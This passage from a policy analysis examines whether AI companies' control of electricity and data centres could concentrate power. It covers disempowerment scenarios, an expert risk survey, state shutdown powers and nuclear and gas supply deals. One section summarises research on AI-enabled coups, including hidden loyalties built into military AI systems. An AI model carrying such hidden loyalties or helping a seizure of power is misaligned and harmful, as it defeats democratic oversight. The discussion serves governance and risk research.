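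Like today's bidding for scarce supply, this outcome doesn't depend on how few companies there are. The world is also not close to it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) concludes that current projections do not establish that AI will cause a global shortage of electricity, though uses compete where grid capacity is limited. For this local competition to leave people without necessities, AI would also have to destroy most of the income people now earn from work.

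*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. A long shortage of power plants and transformers could interrupt that progress. In that case, scarce energy would delay the catastrophe, and the companies would bring it closer by trying to end the scarcity.

The argument is also a problem for public ownership, which some critics of corporate power favour. If a government took over the data centres and shared the profits among its citizens, they would depend on the state for that income, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

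### Small groups that seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster and more deliberate route. People who seize power today need soldiers and officials, who can refuse their orders. If AI could do those jobs, a small group might be able to seize power without their cooperation.

The group could seize power in several ways. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is unusually good at designing weapons, breaking into computers or planning strategy. Those responsible might be politicians, generals or company executives, perhaps working together.

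Computing matters most in this argument. The number of AI workers a group can run depends on its chips, so a company with a large share of the world's advanced chips would start with an advantage. Electricity matters because the chips need it. But a general who relied on hidden loyalties in the army's software would not need to own a power plant, or even a data centre. Davidson and colleagues' main remedies also concern the AI systems themselves. They want auditors to look for hidden loyalties, developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and several institutions to have access to the strongest systems.

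### How energy enters the argument in recent work

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) gives energy a more central role by including energy networks in the infrastructure it treats as a source of structural power. But it mainly argues that whoever controls computing affects who can develop advanced models and who has to rely on someone else's.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), on human rights in the European Union, describes how a lead in computing can grow. Advanced AI has large fixed costs, including electricity and data centres, and these costs favour firms that can reserve scarce capacity years ahead. More computing produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing. On this account, an early grid connection could be worth far more to a company than the electricity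 it delivers in its first year.

Energy may have received little attention because of how researchers divide the subject. Akimitsu points out that research on concentration in AI mostly examines models, which are at the opposite end of the supply chain from power plants. Research on infrastructure often addresses dangers other than concentration. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, warns that AI built into critical infrastructure could turn a local fault into a widespread failure, no matter who owned the equipment.

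### How 272 experts rate the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts on AI risks using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

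The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, then assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

One of the 24 was power centralisation, which the survey defined as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. The definition does not mention energy, though "resources" could include it. These were the ratings:

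| Measure | Rating for power centralisation |
|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47, fourth highest (the top three scored 3.49) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, with no new efforts | 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8) |
| The same, with pragmatic efforts | 11% |
| Experts who put it among their top three concerns | 23.5%, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8% |

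The experts thought that ordinary precautions would help less here than with some other risks. For competition between AI developers, for example, such precautions cut the estimate from about 17 per cent to 7 per cent. One expert said that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the process hard to reverse by technical means.

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something like the collapse of democracy worldwide. The 18 per cent is therefore not the chance of a permanent loss of control. The financial threshold is below the $145 billion that Meta alone may spend on capital projects this year. The definition also combines inequality and coups, so an expert worried about one could have given the same answer as an expert worried about the other.

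The sample probably also raises the estimates. Some experts nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who answer such surveys may be more worried than their peers. Domain experts also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than good forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, though with a far stricter definition (800 million deaths in one case). The survey is stronger evidence that experts rank concentrated power among the most serious risks from AI than it is for any particular probability.

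### Harm in itself, weaker regulation and permanence

Arguments about concentrated power often combine three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that concentration is harmful in itself requires the fewest assumptions. If a few people decide how AI and the energy for it are used, everyone else has lost their say, even if the decisions are good. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this in what they call relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their influence shrinks. This may be a serious wrong, but it is not by itself a catastrophe in the sense of mass death or collapse.

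The claim that concentration weakens safety regulation requires evidence that large companies get laxer rules than small ones would. Laxer rules could result from lobbying, or from outsiders being unable to check what the companies tell regulators. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* notes that university researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced systems.

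But concentration could also make regulation easier, because a regulator would have fewer companies to inspect. The experts in the Delphi study rated competition between developers as severely as concentrated power, since a company in a race has reason to release unsafe systems. Splitting one large AI company into four might reduce its political influence but also speed up the race. It is unclear whether concentration makes AI less safe on balance, and more competition in energy supply would not resolve that question.

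The argument for existential risk depends mostly on the claim that concentrated power is hard to reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing authority to AI does not by itself make people permanently powerless. People may still have the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent powerlessness has to explain why all of these would fail.

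### Whether a government could take the power back

Physical infrastructure seems at first to count strongly against permanence. A large data centre cannot be hidden or moved. The IEA's figure of 50 GW for planned AI projects covers fewer than 100 projects, so a government could find every one on its territory from utility records alone. It could then cut off the electricity, withdraw a reactor's licence or send in the police. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), on the balance of power between people, states, companies and AI, lists bans, nationalisation and kill switches among the state's means of controlling AI.

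The law can slow this down. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. But these are obstacles to a president acting alone, and Congress could remove the first by authorizing a seizure.

The most direct connection between control of power plants and the fear of catastrophe is probably that a company with its own power supply would be harder to stop. A data centre on the grid shuts down once the utility disconnects it and its backup generators run out of fuel, usually within days. One with an on-site gas plant keeps running until someone closes the pipeline. A conventional reactor can run for 18 months or more between refuellings, so withholding fuel would take a long time to work. To stop it sooner, officials would have to order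 a shutdown and enforce the order. Owning energy therefore removes the gentlest way of stopping an AI company, though the state could still use force.

A government that seized a company's buildings would not recover everything. A trained model is a set of files that the company can copy to another country, where that government has no authority. The government would still have the chips, but it would need people who could run them.

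Seizure also moves the power to whoever carries it out, which is good if a lawful government is stopping a dangerous company but very bad if the head of state is planning a coup. *The Digital Gorilla* warns that emergency powers over AI can become permanent, and recommends laws that make them expire automatically.

A more fundamental reply is that a government might lose the ability or the will to act while the buildings stayed exactly where they were. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) considers the objection that AI systems depend on infrastructure that people run, and answers: "Human dependence does not by itself preserve human control." (It also warns about concentrated "decision-energy", but this is a metaphor for the speed, impact and reach of decisions and has nothing to do with electricity.)

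A state could lose the ability to act if it relied on AI for tax collection, policing and the grid. Turning off the data centres would then turn off much of the government. It might also no longer understand the systems well enough to know when to intervene. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap between what AI can do at a given time, C_AI(t), and what people and institutions can control, C_control(t):

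G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can calculate G, and a growing gap does not prove that control has failed. Still, the formula shows that control requires officials to notice the danger in time as well as have access to a switch.

A government could lose the will to close data centres that it can still reach. Suppose it would give up at most 10 per cent of its revenue to end a serious abuse by AI companies. It would be willing to close the data centres if the companies and the businesses that depend on them supplied 4 per cent of its revenue, but not if they supplied 40 per cent. It could try to seize the data centres and keep them running, as the oil states did with their wells, but only if it had enough skilled staff and they cooperated.

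This reply makes permanence plausible, but it relies on a degree of dependence that no large country has reached. It also implies that a government can act most easily while AI supplies little of its revenue and does little of its work, which is when the danger still looks speculative. If dependence grows slowly, there may never be an obvious moment to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to start measuring the change now, for example through AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. It would also be useful to measure the share of data centre capacity that can run without the public grid.

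## The view that governments keep the stronger position

The opposing view is that governments hold the stronger position, whether or not they use it. It rests on four independent arguments: a company cannot take a data centre with it when it leaves, governments have legal powers that no customer has, AI companies bid against one another, and their money pays for power plants that might otherwise close or never be built. Some researchers add that electricity and chips are unusually good points at which to regulate AI.

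### Bargaining after the money is spent

The economist Raymond Vernon introduced the idea of the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book on multinational companies. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, explain the theory, which goes roughly like this:

1. Before it invests, a company can choose among several countries, or has skills that the host country lacks. The host offers tax breaks and other favours to attract it.
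2. The company builds something it cannot take away, such as a mine.
3. Local firms learn the business, so the host needs the company less. If the mine earns more than anyone expected, the original terms start to look too generous.
4. The host demands more, from higher taxes up to outright seizure.

Chile nationalised two American copper companies in 1971. Anaconda, which had no allies in the country, received no compensation. Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad, and got back nearly the full value of its investment.

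The bargaining model above shows how this could work for a data centre. Before construction, the company's next-best site was worth 60 to it, and it got 75 of the 100 the deal was worth. Suppose it has now built, and leaving would mean writing off 30 on the buildings and the grid connection, so the next-best site is worth only 30 to it. If the host reopens the deal, the company gets 60 and the host 40. If the company also had to abandon its chips, at a further loss of 60, it would get only 30 and the host 70.

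A lot depends on the chips, because they are usually the most expensive part of a data centre and a company can move them by truck. The company may also be able to move the computing work without moving the chips. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) studies the effect of building data centres where energy is plentiful and sending computing work there. A company with sites in many regions could similarly shift work away from a hostile host government, if the law lets the data cross borders and its other sites have spare servers. Few sites have spare servers at the moment, because demand for computing exceeds supply.

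Chips also age quickly. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a data centre's useful life may be shorter than the life of its financing. This is bad for lenders, but it may help the company bargain with the host, which has to persuade it to reinvest each time the chips need replacing.

Eden and colleagues review studies of manufacturers and find that the companies' bargains with host governments mostly held, especially in high-technology sectors, because a company that keeps bringing new technology keeps the host dependent on it. In Mexico, the government was strongest when foreign carmakers first wanted access to its market, and it became weaker once local suppliers and dealers relied on those carmakers.

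A data centre has few local suppliers, but the local government can come to rely on the revenue it brings in. Loudoun County in Virginia gets 38 per cent of its general fund revenue from data centres and has cut homeowners' property-tax rate every year for a decade, according to Tusk Ventures' *A Smarter Deal for the Data Center Boom*. The investment firm rightly presents this as a benefit, but a county in that position would hesitate to confront the companies.

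By February 2026, American politicians from President Trump to local lawmakers were insisting that technology companies pay for the electricity AI needs, as Levy (2026) reported in *Politicians scramble on data centers after putting their voters on the hook*. Abreu's nationwide review finds that states are rewriting their tax incentives to require measurable benefits for communities and ratepayers. These demands fit Vernon's theory only where the new terms bind data centres that already exist. Tougher terms for new data centres show that host governments have become more selective, which is a different kind of strength. A company that expects terms to tighten after it builds will also ask for guarantees beforehand, such as Indiana's tax exemption, which can last 50 years.

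### Legal powers and the will to use them

A government can also cut a data centre's power without bargaining. Texas requires large electricity users to be able to reduce their demand in a grid emergency, according to an overview by the law firm WilmerHale on Mondaq. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, put expected peak demand in most of Texas for summer 2026 at 3.7 GW below the previous year's, because the grid operator could curtail more data centres. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) report this in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a guide for Congress. Nebraska, Utah and Texas also let utilities limit service to data centres in certain cases, according to a survey for the Connecticut General Assembly (2025).

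Companies could avoid some of these rules by leaving the grid, but so far very few have. Lawson and colleagues cite an analysis in which a quarter of planned data centre capacity was to use its own power plants. By mid-2026 only 2.2 per cent of that planned private generation, about 2 GW, was running. A bill in Congress would exempt off-grid electricity systems from federal utility regulation, but JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* points out that state and local rules on siting and permits would still apply.

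Owning a reactor would expose a company to more state power, because the government's authority over nuclear plants is unusually broad. The U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to suspend licences, take back nuclear material and order a plant to operate once Congress has declared a war or national emergency. The Commission may also send people into the plant to take the material or run the facility. The owner has no right to refuse, but the government must pay just compensation for any damage.

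Officials may have such powers but not want to use them. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, has brought a case against the state's utility commission, alleging that it improperly gave up its authority when it determined the cost of energy for a proposed data centre (Boondoggle, *The Cult of Data Centers*). If the allegation is right, the company gained more from the commission's reluctance than it could have from owning a power plant.

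Federal, state and local authorities also work against one another. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* describes a West Virginia law that forbids counties and municipalities from limiting data centres "in any way", while New York's governor has paused their construction across the state. President Trump's orders speed up federal permits, but *Federal AI Data Center Policy Meets Resistance from State Lawmakers* (Scarboro and Miller, 2026) notes that the orders do not override the states' authority over land use, zoning or utilities, though Congress could try to change that. Nobody knows how far federal authority over data centres extends, and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told E&E News that he expects disputes between the states and FERC to go to court.

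It is unclear whether this confusion helps the companies. A company that loses in a county can appeal to the state legislature and then to the federal government. But local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of data centre development in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a thousand local objections, each reasonable on its own, add up to a national constraint on the industry.

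### Companies that bid against one another

Competition between AI companies could raise what a host or a power plant owner gets, without anyone using legal powers. In the earlier model, before construction, the host would get 10 without a deal and 25 with one. If a second company offers the host 35, its outside option rises to 35, and the first company has to give it 37.5 to win the site.

The companies can afford to bid high because delay costs them more than electricity does. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a proposal for designing data centres and grids together, notes that interrupting the training of a leading model can delay a product worth billions, so a few thousand dollars in payments for cutting demand hardly matter. A rough calculation for a whole site gives a similar result. At the earlier figure of $1.4 billion per 100 MW, a 1,000 MW data centre costs $14 billion. If financing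 costs 8 per cent a year, each month without power wastes about $93 million. Paying 10 per cent more for electricity, at the Indiana spending level above, would add about $49 million a year.

They also want many of the same resources. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that new AI sites form tight geographical clusters instead of spreading out to be near users, as older data centres did. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have all signed contracts involving nuclear reactors in Pennsylvania, and Pendleton and Schuessler report that Talen, which sells to Amazon, now has about half its output under long-term contracts.

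But private companies own those reactors, and the state gets little of their gains from higher prices except through taxes. Rivalry strengthens the public's bargaining position only over what a public body controls, such as land, permits and tax terms.

Even there, a county may compete hard against other counties without learning that three companies want its land. Brookings describes site selection as an often secretive process that pits states and localities against one another and rushes local officials into complicated negotiations.

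Utilities can also overestimate demand for power, because developers file speculative requests and one project that applies to five utilities can look like five projects. ProMarket cites a forecast that 30 to 50 per cent of the data centre capacity planned for 2026 would not materialise by the end of the year. A utility that mistakes such requests for real demand may build too much capacity, which would weaken its bargaining position because it would need customers to use the excess.

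The companies sometimes cooperate instead of competing. Microsoft has worked with Google and the steelmaker Nucor to combine their demand for new nuclear power. They aim to reassure lenders, and this may well get plants built, but a developer that deals with a group of buyers has fewer competing offers to bargain with.

### Plants that would otherwise close or never open

The companies argue that they add to the electricity supply. Meta said in a press release that its agreements with the reactor developers TerraPower and Oklo give the developers "business certainty" to raise money and "ultimately add more energy capacity to the grid". This reasoning is sound, because a power plant costs a great deal before it earns anything, and lenders are more willing to finance one when a rich customer has promised to buy its output for 20 years.

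The best examples are old plants. Before Meta's contract, Constellation had planned to close the Clinton reactor in 2027. It is also restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that closed in 2019, because Microsoft agreed to buy its full 835 MW. A different reactor at the site partly melted down in 1979. Constellation expects to spend about $1.6 billion on the restart, and a $1 billion federal loan is helping to fund it, so the public is taking some of the risk too.

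The case is much weaker for new reactors. Pendleton and Schuessler find that the companies have not provided the financial backing for an "order book", meaning enough firm orders to build a fleet. Their investments in developers are mostly modest, and the 6.1 GW that these partnerships might deliver by the mid-2030s depends on designs that nobody has yet operated commercially. Contracts with existing plants can also add less new supply than they appear to. Meta's deal with Vistra covers 2.6 GW, but only 433 MW of that comes from increasing the plants' output.

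Supply that would not otherwise exist helps other customers, but it doesn't necessarily give the public the stronger bargaining position. If a region needs a new plant and only Meta will back it, the region depends on Meta. The region's position improves once the plant is running on the shared grid, because the plant can serve other customers after the contract ends and Meta cannot take it away. A plant that serves only one data centre leaves the region with much less.

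A proposal in Fortune (2026) for a "Capacity Expansion Bargain" would have companies pay the costs they cause, bring new power onto the grid and publish data on their operations. In return, governments would honour agreed tax and permitting terms. In Vernon's theory, the host government's advantage is that it can change such terms later. Governments would therefore be giving up that advantage in return for electricity. Officials should recognise that they are making this trade, which may be fair if they get enough in return.

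### Electricity and chips as places to regulate AI

Researchers on AI governance have a different reason for thinking that physical infrastructure favours the state. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare the things that go into an AI system. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, which makes them hard to control. Computing power is easier to control for four reasons:

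- It is detectable, because the largest systems need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power.
- It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure how fast they work.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

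A government could require reports on large training runs, or steer computing towards uses it favours. It could also punish companies that break the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments might bar such companies from accumulating a large concentration of advanced chips.

Electricity shares only some of these advantages. It is easy to meter and hard to hide in large amounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 MW, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that satellite images show the power lines for such sites. But a company that one utility turns away can go to another, or burn gas. Electricity is therefore more useful for finding AI data centres than for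 stopping companies from running them. Restricting chips works better for stopping them, but only the few governments with authority over chipmakers can do it, while most countries can regulate the data centres on their land.

More recent work gives less reason for confidence in detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that large sites are mostly detectable but small ones much less so, and that control over the supply of chips remains more effective. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. At that rate, the same computing would need roughly a tenth of the electricity after five years. The difficulty of detection is a serious problem for a treaty that depends on finding secret projects, but it matters less in dealings with Amazon or Meta, whose sites are enormous and publicly known.

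Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically feasible, but the harder problem is political. A government that can see every data centre may not want to restrain them. The Climate and Community Institute, an advocacy group, argues that American officials now treat AI as "too strategic to fail". The West Virginia legislature cited competition with China when it took away local control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, argues that countries that host the build-out will shape who controls AI and what values it contains. This suggests that hosts are powerful, but an official who believes it will also be reluctant to lose a data centre over the price of electricity.

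This can happen to stronger states too. A government that can direct energy against market signals, as Kalra and colleagues describe in China and the Gulf, could dictate terms to an AI company, or it could make everyone else pay for the company's power. *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's site, makes the broader objection that attention to data centres can obscure the political and financial influence AI companies have elsewhere. For example, a company might concede to a county over water use and still get the federal policy it wants.

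The US federal government is both a partner in the AI industry and its regulator. Data & Society (2026) reports that it is reducing the financial risk of building data centres and energy infrastructure, opening foreign markets and buying shares in important firms in the AI supply chain. Doing all this takes a powerful government, but the shares are worth more if the building boom continues, which gives the government a financial reason to be lenient with the companies when their interests conflict with those of ratepayers.

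## Whether AI companies control power plants or only buy from them

AI companies have so far bought a great deal of electricity but very few power plants. None of the hyperscalers owns an operating reactor, and most of the nuclear output they have contracted for comes from plants that were already running. However, some of them now own gas, solar or battery equipment, or the firms that develop it.

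### Thirteen gigawatts of nuclear deals

Pendleton and Schuessler list the nuclear agreements that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced by March 2026. Together these could supply up to 13 GW. Just over half of that would come through power purchase agreements, and the rest through partnerships with companies that design reactors or prepare sites for them.

| Company | Purchase agreements (GW) | Partnerships (GW) |
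|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Amazon | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Meta | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Microsoft | 0.8 | None |
| Total | 6.9 | 6.1 |

If the reactors ran for 90 per cent of the year, 13 GW would produce about 102 TWh (13 × 8,760 × 0.9, divided by 1,000). Pendleton and Schuessler compare this with a mid-range projection of 560 TWh for US data centre demand in 2035. Even if every project succeeded, the deals would cover only about 18 per cent of that demand.

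That percentage is a little too low for the four companies, because the 560 TWh includes everyone else's data centres. But the 102 TWh is arguably too high, because roughly 40 TWh of it would come from reactors that were already supplying the grid when the companies signed, and roughly 50 TWh depends on new reactor designs. Only about 10 TWh would come from restarting a closed reactor and from "uprates", upgrades that get more power out of a working reactor.

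The total also depends on what counts as a deal. It includes all 2.8 GW of Meta's agreement with the reactor developer TerraPower, although Meta is initially supporting only two of the eight possible reactors. It includes only the first four small reactors that Amazon is backing in Washington state, although their designer, X-energy, hopes to bring more than 5 GW of projects online by 2039. It leaves out Google's October 2025 agreement to support the restart of the Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa.

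### Why the companies prefer to be customers

Pendleton and Schuessler conclude that the companies would rather buy nuclear power than own or develop the plants. The main reason is that a new nuclear plant has traditionally taken 10 to 15 years from planning to operation, while more than 700 data centres were under construction in the United States in March 2026. The country's newest reactors, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were finished seven years late and cost more than $30 billion.

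Other sources can come online much sooner. Developers planned to add 43.4 GW of large solar plants in 2026. Solar panels produce nothing at night and far less over a year than a reactor of the same capacity, but at a typical 25 per cent of full output, these plants would still generate about 95 TWh a year. That is nearly as much as all the nuclear deals together, and it would be available most of a decade earlier.

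Money is another reason for AI companies to buy power rather than own reactors. Amazon sold $53 billion of bonds in March 2026 and Alphabet sold $20 billion in February, largely to pay for data centres. A company already borrowing this much has less to spend on a reactor that might earn nothing until 2035.

Owners also have to answer for accidents and waste. The United States has no permanent repository for spent fuel, which sits in temporary storage at 79 sites in 39 states. Pendleton and Schuessler think the shareholders of companies now signing contracts will probably never pay for its disposal. So the public has some reason to want these companies to take on more of an owner's responsibilities, which critics who worry only about ownership tend to overlook.

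AI companies' preference for buying power could change if small reactors become affordable. Companies could then put reactors on data centre campuses and control them directly, as Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects. For now, the US government is closer to owning part of the nuclear industry than the hyperscalers are. Its $80 billion partnership with the reactor maker Westinghouse gives it a share of profits, which it may be able to convert into a 20 per cent stake.

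### What a contract gives the buyer

Nuclear contracts can sound alike in a press release and still give the buyer quite different things.

Under its contract with Talen, Amazon can buy up to 1.9 GW of electricity from the Susquehanna plant until 2042, with options to extend. Deliveries should reach the full amount by 2032. Because FERC refused the original direct connection, the power travels over the ordinary grid. Amazon gets a long-term claim on the output, which Talen can't promise to anyone else. But Talen keeps the plant and the licence. It also gets steadier income and depends less on market prices and federal tax credits.

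Meta's contract at Clinton is only for clean-energy credits, which cover 1,121 MW and let Meta count the reactor's carbon-free output towards its own climate target. If the plant needed $45 per megawatt-hour to stay open and the market paid $35, a buyer could make up the difference by paying $10 for each credit. The plant would produce about 8.8 million MWh a year, so the credits would cost $88 million, and the power would go to the same customers as before.

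Meta's contract with the Clinton plant works much like a subsidy. Illinois had been subsidising the plant since 2017 through a charge on electricity bills. That programme ends in 2027, and Meta's money replaces it. Ratepayers no longer have to support the plant, but its future now depends on a private contract. When that contract ends after 20 years, the state may have to decide again whether to pay.

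Microsoft's contract at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, is to buy power from a reactor that isn't running yet. Microsoft probably had more influence than Amazon had at Susquehanna, because Constellation needed a buyer before it would commit to the repairs. If Microsoft withdrew, though, Constellation could presumably find another technology company to replace it.

None of these contracts lets the buyer shut down a reactor or withhold its electricity from a town. If Amazon stopped taking power from Susquehanna, other customers would have more. A buyer has the most influence just before the owner commits money to a restart or a licence extension, and again when the contract is about to expire.

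### Existing and new output in the latest contracts

The companies signed several more contracts in the autumn of 2026. In one, Amazon agreed to buy 690 MW for 20 years from Calvert Cliffs, Maryland's only nuclear plant, which produces about 40 per cent of the state's electricity. According to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026), the contract will help Constellation add 190 MW between 2030 and 2032 and seek 20-year extensions to licences that expire in 2034 and 2036.

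Google followed with a larger deal. Corio (2026), in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, describes Google as the "anchor customer" for uprates at 11 Constellation reactors, which will add 890 MW to the PJM grid before the end of 2032. *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Google and Constellation also signed a 15-year agreement for another 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing fleet, about three times the capacity the uprates will add.

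The table below covers the hyperscalers' main contracts with existing or restarted US reactors. It counts a restart as new output.

| Buyer and plant | Total (MW) | Already running | New or restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Susquehanna | 1,900 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Meta, Clinton | 1,121 | About 1,091 | About 30 |
| Meta, Vistra's plants | 2,609 | 2,176 | 433 |
| Microsoft, Crane | 835 | 0 | 835 |
| Google, Duane Arnold | About 600 | 0 | About 600 |
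| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs | 690 | 500 | 190 |
| Google, Constellation's fleet | 3,590 | 2,700 | 890 |
| Google, Georgia Power's plants | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Total | About 11,400 | About 8,400 | About 3,100 |

About 73 per cent of the contracted output was already on the grid. Some of it, especially Clinton's, might have disappeared without a buyer. Constellation argues that the 2,700 MW agreement with Google will keep its existing plants economically viable. That argument is less convincing while data centres are raising power prices in PJM, since high prices would help keep those plants open anyway.

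The deals do add output, but the AI companies aren't necessarily carrying all the risk. Joe Dominguez, the head of Constellation, described the Google deal as "funded by private entities". Three weeks later, the Department of Energy offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion for 1.1 GW of uprates at eight plants, according to *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan* (Patel, 2026). The Amazon and Google uprates come to 1.08 GW, so the loan would probably support much of the same work. Constellation would have to repay it, but taxpayers would share the risk of default.

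If a state regulates the sale, the buyer may also need permission. Oracle wants part of the output of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin and says it would cover about $300 million in rising energy costs that other customers would otherwise pay. The state's utility commission still has to approve the arrangement.

A single contract can matter more in a small country. Google has agreed to buy up to half the capacity of Finland's Loviisa plant, which supplies about a tenth of the country's electricity, so one company could have a claim on around 5 per cent of Finnish supply. By comparison, all the US contracts in the table would amount to about 2 per cent of American generation at 90 per cent output.

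### Three restarts, none of them finished

The Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) describes the attempt to reopen three closed plants as unprecedented. Their combined capacity is 2.25 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*. That title is premature, because none of the three was producing power at the end of November 2026. The title also overstates the AI companies' role.

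Palisades in Michigan is the furthest along, and its main customers are not AI companies. Its owner, Holtec, has a federal loan and long-term contracts with two electricity cooperatives, Wolverine and Hoosier. Holtec began loading fuel in August and paused in September after a fuel assembly tilted out of position. By 30 November it had finished loading and closed the reactor vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). "Cold shutdown" here means the reactor is fueled but has not started up.

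*Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (Acharya, 2026) reported in June that Constellation aims to produce power at Crane before the end of 2027. In September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy found that the restart would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). NextEra's Duane Arnold is further behind.

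Palisades shows that the owner of a closed reactor can find customers and finance without a hyperscaler. The public had another way to get this kind of supply, at least at one plant, though it required a large federal loan.

### Gas turbines, developers and trading licences

On-site gas gives a company more control than any of the nuclear contracts. Pendleton and Schuessler report that Microsoft, Amazon and others have sought or received permits for gas generation at data centre sites in several states. An off-grid plant does not have to wait for a grid connection, and its owner can reserve the whole output for one customer.

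Even then, the AI company may not own the plant. In Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building gas plants for a Meta data centre. Williams will own the plants and sell the power to Meta under a long contract. Meta depends on Williams much as it would on a utility, but other customers cannot use the supply.

xAI went further in Memphis. It opened its Colossus data centre in 2024, before the local grid could supply everything it needed, and brought in gas turbines on trailers. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted as many as 35 on the site. xAI argued that temporary turbines did not need an air permit during their first year. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 MW.

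So xAI got its electricity before most of the official scrutiny. In the bargaining model, its ability to run without the grid improved its outside option, and the turbines made its threat to do so believable. But xAI still wanted a grid connection, and the Tennessee Valley Authority approved 150 MW for it in November 2024. xAI also rented many of its turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, so it did not own all the turbines it controlled.

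Alphabet has bought Intersect Power, a developer that builds solar farms, batteries and gas plants, some of them alongside data centres. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $4.75 billion in cash and take on debt. The price is about 2 per cent of what Alphabet may spend on capital projects in 2026. Alphabet gets Intersect's staff and several gigawatts of projects in development or under construction. It left the plants already operating in Texas, and the whole Californian business, to other investors.

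Alphabet's purchase of Intersect is the clearest case of a hyperscaler moving from buying power to producing it. Alphabet can decide where Intersect builds next and which projects come first, and it could stop Intersect from working for a rival. However, Alphabet left out the operating plants and so passed up a chance to become a large supplier to others. The purchase looks more like an attempt to speed up its own data centres than the start of a power company that sells to the public.

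Some technology companies can also sell electricity. FERC gave a Google subsidiary permission to trade wholesale power at market prices in 2010 and did the same for Apple in 2016. Meta applied in 2025. With this permission, a company can sign a long contract for more power than it needs at first and sell the rest, which makes it easier to back a new plant years before a data centre is ready.

Trading electricity can change whether a company wants high or low prices. Suppose it has bought 1,000 MW at a fixed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, and a heatwave pushes the market price to $500. If it cuts its own use by 300 MW for four hours and sells the difference, it takes in $600,000. This helps the grid by leaving more power for others. But a company that often has power to sell gains from high prices, while an ordinary customer always wants low ones. FERC examines whether applicants have market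 power before it grants them permission to sell, and it can punish manipulation.

### Where the AI supply chain is concentrated

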